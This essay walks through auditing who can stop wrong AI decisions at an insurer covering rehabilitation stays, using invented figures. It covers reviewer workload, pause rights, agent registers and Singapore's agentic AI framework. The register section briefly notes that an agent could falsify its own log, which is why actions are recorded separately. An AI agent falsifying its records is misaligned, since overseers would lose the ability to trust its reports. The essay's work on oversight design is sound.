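An insurer can comply with the laws on human oversight and still make decisions that nobody could have stopped, because most of these laws cover only what the official reviewer must know and be allowed to do. To find the remaining gaps, the insurer has to go through the ways a single decision can go wrong and ask who could have stopped each one.

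### An audit in five steps

1. Pick one decision and write down every step until it takes effect, including what happens if nobody does anything.
2. List the ways it can be wrong, in both directions. Appeals and front-line staff will supply some of them. Independent experts can find more by judging a random sample of old files again.
3. For each error, write down who could notice it, who could judge it and who could stop it.
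4. Measure how much time there is before the harm becomes irreversible, and how long the facts take to reach someone who can judge them and act.
5. Mark every error for which no single person or body qualifies in time.

The sample in step 2 must include refusals. If a request needs two approvals and is refused at the first step, the second person never sees it, so the records show no disagreement. An insurer that re-examines only the requests it approved will find payments it shouldn't have made, but will miss patients who were wrongly refused care.

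*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the person in a workflow may also have no practical way to check the work. This is easy to overlook in step 3, because a reviewer can look qualified on an organisation chart even if checking each file would take an hour.

### The audit at the insurer

Suppose the insurer audits its decisions about rehabilitation stays (all figures are invented). Its software projects the length of 120 stays each working day, and the medical reviewer spends three of her six hours approving these projections, at 90 seconds each. The case managers, who are physiotherapists, ask for extra days about 20 times a day. The AI system refuses half of these requests. The other 10 go to the reviewer, who needs 15 minutes for each and has three hours left. An AI agent makes the payments, and only the claims director may suspend it.

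| Error | Who could notice | Who could judge | Who could stop it | Time available | Time needed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays for extra days the patient doesn't need | Reviewer | Reviewer | Reviewer | 3 days | Half a day | No |
| The AI system refuses extra days she needs | Case manager | Case manager | Nobody | 3 days | – | Yes |
| She gets worse on her last afternoon | Case manager | Case manager, reviewer | Reviewer | 2 hours | Half a day | Yes |
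| A software update makes projections too short | Provider | Provider | Reviewer | Weeks | No warning comes | Yes |
| The agent ends payments on the wrong date | Case manager | Data team | Claims director | 120 minutes | 145 minutes | Yes |

Independent doctors reassess 100 of the AI system's refusals of extra days and 100 of its approvals to find out how often it is wrong. They disagree with 20 in each group, so the true error rate in each is probably between 13% and 29%. At 20%, the system makes about 1,000 errors in 5,000 requests a year. The reviewer can stop only the 500 wrong approvals, which leaves 500 wrong refusals that nobody can stop.

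### A repair that opens another gap

The obvious repair is to make the reviewer the final decider, so that she sees every request and treats the AI system's answer as advice. The work on approval chains proves that she can then prevent every wrong result, provided she knows the facts. But she now gets 20 requests a day and still has time to examine only 12. Suppose she picks the other 8 at random and follows the AI system's answer on them, and misjudges 10% of the requests she examines.

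As a second repair, the insurer can give the reviewer more time by assigning ownership of the projections by batch instead of by case. She stops approving them one by one. Instead, a second doctor examines a random sample of 200 projections every quarter and has the authority to halt the software or reopen a whole group of stays. His work takes 200 hours a year, compared with the 750 hours she spent on her 90-second approvals. She then has six hours a day for requests, enough to examine 24.

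| Per year | Before | Reviewer decides every request | She also stops approving projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests she examines | 2,500 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong refusals no one could stop | 500 | 200 | 0 |
| Wrong payments no one could stop | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Her own mistakes | 250 | 300 | 500 |
| All wrong decisions on requests | 750 | 700 | 500 |

The first repair alone achieves very little, because it prevents some wrong refusals but opens a gap for wrong payments, which she used to have time to catch. After both repairs, 500 decisions are still wrong, but in each case someone could have got it right.

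Each repair also has a drawback that the table leaves out. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people who are too exposed to blame choose the decision that is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who refuses the sickest patients to keep his death rate down. A reviewer who answers for every extra day might start to refuse doubtful requests. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend judging people by how they decided rather than by how the case turned out. Romanchuk and Bondar note that batch ownership requires new roles and a willingness to accept risk in the aggregate. The second doctor will leave most individual errors uncorrected. An insurer that promises in its policies that a doctor decides every case, as Cigna did, can't simply drop the individual approvals, though spending 90 seconds on each may not keep that promise either.

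### Keeping the load within what the reviewer can examine

The second repair works only while requests stay well below 24 a day. If they arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the simplest model of a queue gives an average wait, in working days, of

$$W=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

Here μ is the number of requests she can examine in a day and λ is the number that arrive. If 20 requests arrive a day, the average wait is a quarter of a working day. At 23 it is a whole day, and at 24 or more the queue keeps growing.

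She is likely to start reading faster well before that. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who glances at an AI system's draft, estimates the risk of an error and checks the draft properly only if the risk seems high enough. Every minute she spends on one draft delays all the others, so a longer queue makes her more selective about what she checks, even if nobody tells her to lower her standards.

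*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes limiting how much each reviewer handles, with a separate limit for each level of risk. When the work exceeds a limit, the company has to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Romanchuk and Bondar agree that this preserves responsibility, but the company gives up much of the speed it bought the system for.

A badly designed limit also only moves the queue. If the insurer accepts 20 requests a day, the patient who makes the 21st gets no decision, and payment ends anyway. The insurer should therefore keep paying until the reviewer has decided. If a day in the centre costs $500, a backlog of six patients costs $3,000 a day, which gives the insurer a good reason to hire a second reviewer.

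Someone also has to choose which requests go first. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that a mechanism that chooses by judging their content runs into a dilemma, and looks for ways to limit the load without judging content. At the insurer, an AI system that picked the most deserving requests would regain the power to refuse the others. Sorting requests by hours until payment ends avoids this because it needs only a date.

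Automated checks can take over part of the work, but they can make the figures look better than they are. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) calculates the share of checking that gets done as

$$m+(1-m)\,\frac{V}{\kappa G}$$

*G* is the number of outputs, *m* is the share of checking that a machine can do, κ is the human work each output still needs, and *V* is the human capacity available. If a machine can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, 60% of the checking gets done. For a responsibility gap, the half left to people that they have time to check matters more than the 60% total, because a machine that confirms a date doesn't enable anyone to stop the decision.

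### Letting staff pause a decision

Two of the remaining gaps come from a lack of time. If the case manager is allowed to postpone the end of a payment, the patient who gets worse on her last afternoon stays in the centre until the reviewer has read the request. If he is also allowed to suspend the agent, the insurer responds to a wrong date in about 60 minutes rather than 145.

This right does little good if using it harms his career. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop the whole factory without punishment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise requires that people working under a throughput target be able to override a system without harming their careers. An insurer that gave its case managers a pause button but kept a 1% target like naviHealth's would have gained very little.

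If case managers' pauses extend four stays a day by one day each, the insurer pays an extra $500,000 a year. If treating a fall costs $20,000, the insurer recovers this money when the pauses prevent 25 falls a year, or one for every 40 patients who stay longer.

Delaying the irreversible step can be much cheaper. The agent could send its notices a day before payment ends instead of two hours before the centres act on them. The insurer would have a day to discover a wrong date, and patients whose dates are right wouldn't stay any longer. This doesn't help a patient who gets worse on her last afternoon, so the insurer still needs the pause.

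### Buying information from the provider

None of these repairs deals with the software update, because the provider still hasn't told anyone about it. The second doctor's sample might reveal a widespread fault, but a fault that affects 1 stay in 200 would appear about once in each quarterly sample and look like an exception.

The insurer can ask for a contract that requires the provider to report known faults and changes within, say, two days. This will probably raise the price or leave fewer providers to choose from. The contract should also name the person at the insurer who receives the reports, and that person needs the authority to add days for every affected patient. Otherwise a warning could sit in a shared inbox, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did.

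### A register of agents

The insurer can suspend an agent only if it knows the agent exists. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents in their systems, while only a fifth had a set procedure for shutting down agents they no longer needed. They call the figures rough because a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey.

They propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, no more permissions than the purpose requires, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. A separate system records what the agent did, because an agent could falsify its own log. The insurer's entry might read:

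| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of payments, with a named deputy for nights and weekends |
| Purpose | Start and end payments on the dates the reviewer has approved |
| Permissions | Change payment dates, but not the approved number of days |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 |
| Last tested stop | 12 minutes, on a Sunday |

This section adds the deputy and the test to their register, but elsewhere they ask for a stop that someone has used or tested, and they treat any other stop as only a claim. Without the deputy, the insurer might have a named owner who was as hard to reach as the claims director.

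*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes a similar register with a review date. An expiry date is safer, because an agent keeps running if its owner forgets the review but stops if she forgets the renewal. However, the insurer has to decide what happens when the agent stops. If the agent only ends payments, they will continue at the insurer's expense. If it also makes payments, the centres will go unpaid and may send patients home.

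A register mainly helps people find the right person quickly. Nearly all the specialists Elsayed and Jones interviewed thought an inventory of agents and their owners was necessary to explain what agents do, but this is expert opinion rather than evidence that registers prevent harm.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government has tried to allocate these responsibilities in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The country's digital ministry announced the framework on 22 January 2026 in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The May 2026 version from IMDA, the government agency responsible for the framework, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. The law firm Bird & Bird explains in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that compliance is voluntary, but companies remain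 legally accountable for what their agents do.

The framework suggests duties for four groups within a company. Leaders set the permitted uses and the process for escalating problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, and security teams protect them from attack. Users complete their training, follow the rules and report problems. These duties cover an agent's design and operation well, but the framework gives little guidance on who can stop a single decision. The insurer could assign all these duties and still have a case manager who could only report that the AI system had wrongly refused six days.

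IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible, unusual or high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in healthcare. Approvers should have the expertise to judge the action and should get a short, clear request instead of a long log. Companies should also monitor how often approvers override the agent and how quickly they respond, since few overrides or very short response times may be signs of rubber-stamping.

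Some of the advice needs care when the harmful decision is a refusal. IMDA suggests denying an agent's action by default when the human supervisor can't be reached. This keeps the patient in care if the insurer's agent tries to end a payment, but sends her home if the agent tries to add six days. The insurer should therefore choose the default by its effect on the patient, which here means continuing payment.

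IMDA also recommends that every agent have its own identity, limited permissions and an entry in a central system. It allows companies to tie that identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. This is weaker than requiring a named owner, because an identity tied only to a department doesn't show whom to call there.

The framework advises companies to set out obligations such as security and performance guarantees in their contracts with outside providers, and to ask the providers to disclose what the agent can do. If the disclosures are inadequate, it advises companies to restrict the agent's use or look for an alternative. An insurer would itself have to add a duty for the provider to report newly discovered faults.

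### Has anyone tested these repairs?

There seems to be no published trial that measures whether any of these repairs leads people to stop more wrong AI decisions in a working company. The available support is much weaker:

| Repair | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| Limit on the reviewer's load | Models of queues and capacity |
| Owner for the batch | Companies' descriptions of their own practice |
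| One final decider | Mathematical proof |
| Right to pause a decision | Factory practice, such as Toyota's |
| Fault reports from the provider | Cases in which a warning was missing or late |
| Delay before irreversible steps | Arithmetic and past incidents |
| Agent register | Interviews and surveys |

Rosenbacke and colleagues say the theories they draw on don't establish that their measures will work. They also disclose that three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review. IMDA's case studies from PwC, Tencent and X0PA describe who approves what, but not how many errors the approvers caught. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that nearly all of its evidence on oversight predates agents that work on long tasks.

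The insurer could run its own trial by giving half its case managers, chosen at random, the right to pause a decision, and comparing how often patients in each group return to hospital. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the return rate from 10% to 8%, it would need about 3,200 stays in each group, which it handles in 11 weeks. In practice it would need somewhat more, because patients with the same case manager have similar outcomes.

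It should also repeat the measurement later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2018 study by Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. Case managers might similarly pause many decisions in the first month and hardly any a year later.

### When to leave a gap open

Some gaps aren't worth closing. Suppose another of the insurer's agents refunds patients' taxi fares, which average $30, and wrongly refuses 2% of them. Checking a claim properly costs $50, while leaving it unchecked costs patients an average of 60 cents. The insurer could instead promise to pay any fare a patient disputes, without asking for proof. If 2% of patients dispute a refusal rightly and 3% wrongly, this costs an average of $1.50 per claim.

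The IT automation company Dayos made a similar choice with its own support requests, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. It scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. For the least risky 60%, the agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a selection every two weeks. For the next 30%, an engineer has to approve the agent's solution, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%.

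This is a sensible method, though Dayos's examples show how easily a company can overestimate what it can undo. Dayos counts password resets and access requests among the fully reversible 60%. If the agent grants access to the wrong person, an engineer can withdraw it, but that person will still know whatever they read in the meantime.

For more serious decisions, Romanchuk and Bondar say a company can let the system act alone and treat the results as the company's liability. They stress that this formalises the gap instead of closing it, and that the legal and governance frameworks for it are largely undeveloped.

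The promise to pay disputed fares works only if patients know about both the refusal and the promise, and if the money arrives in time. A patient who can't afford her next taxi without the refund may miss her treatment, and receiving the $30 a month later won't make up for that. Someone at the insurer should therefore track who disputes refusals and how often, in case the errors repeatedly affect the same patients.

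The insurer can't use this argument for the rehabilitation stay, because paying for six days afterwards doesn't restore the recovery the patient lost. The insurer also has to repeat the audit if it later gives the taxi agent more to decide. If the agent starts to approve wheelchairs, a patient who is wrongly refused one and can't afford to buy it will have to manage without it until somebody corrects the mistake.
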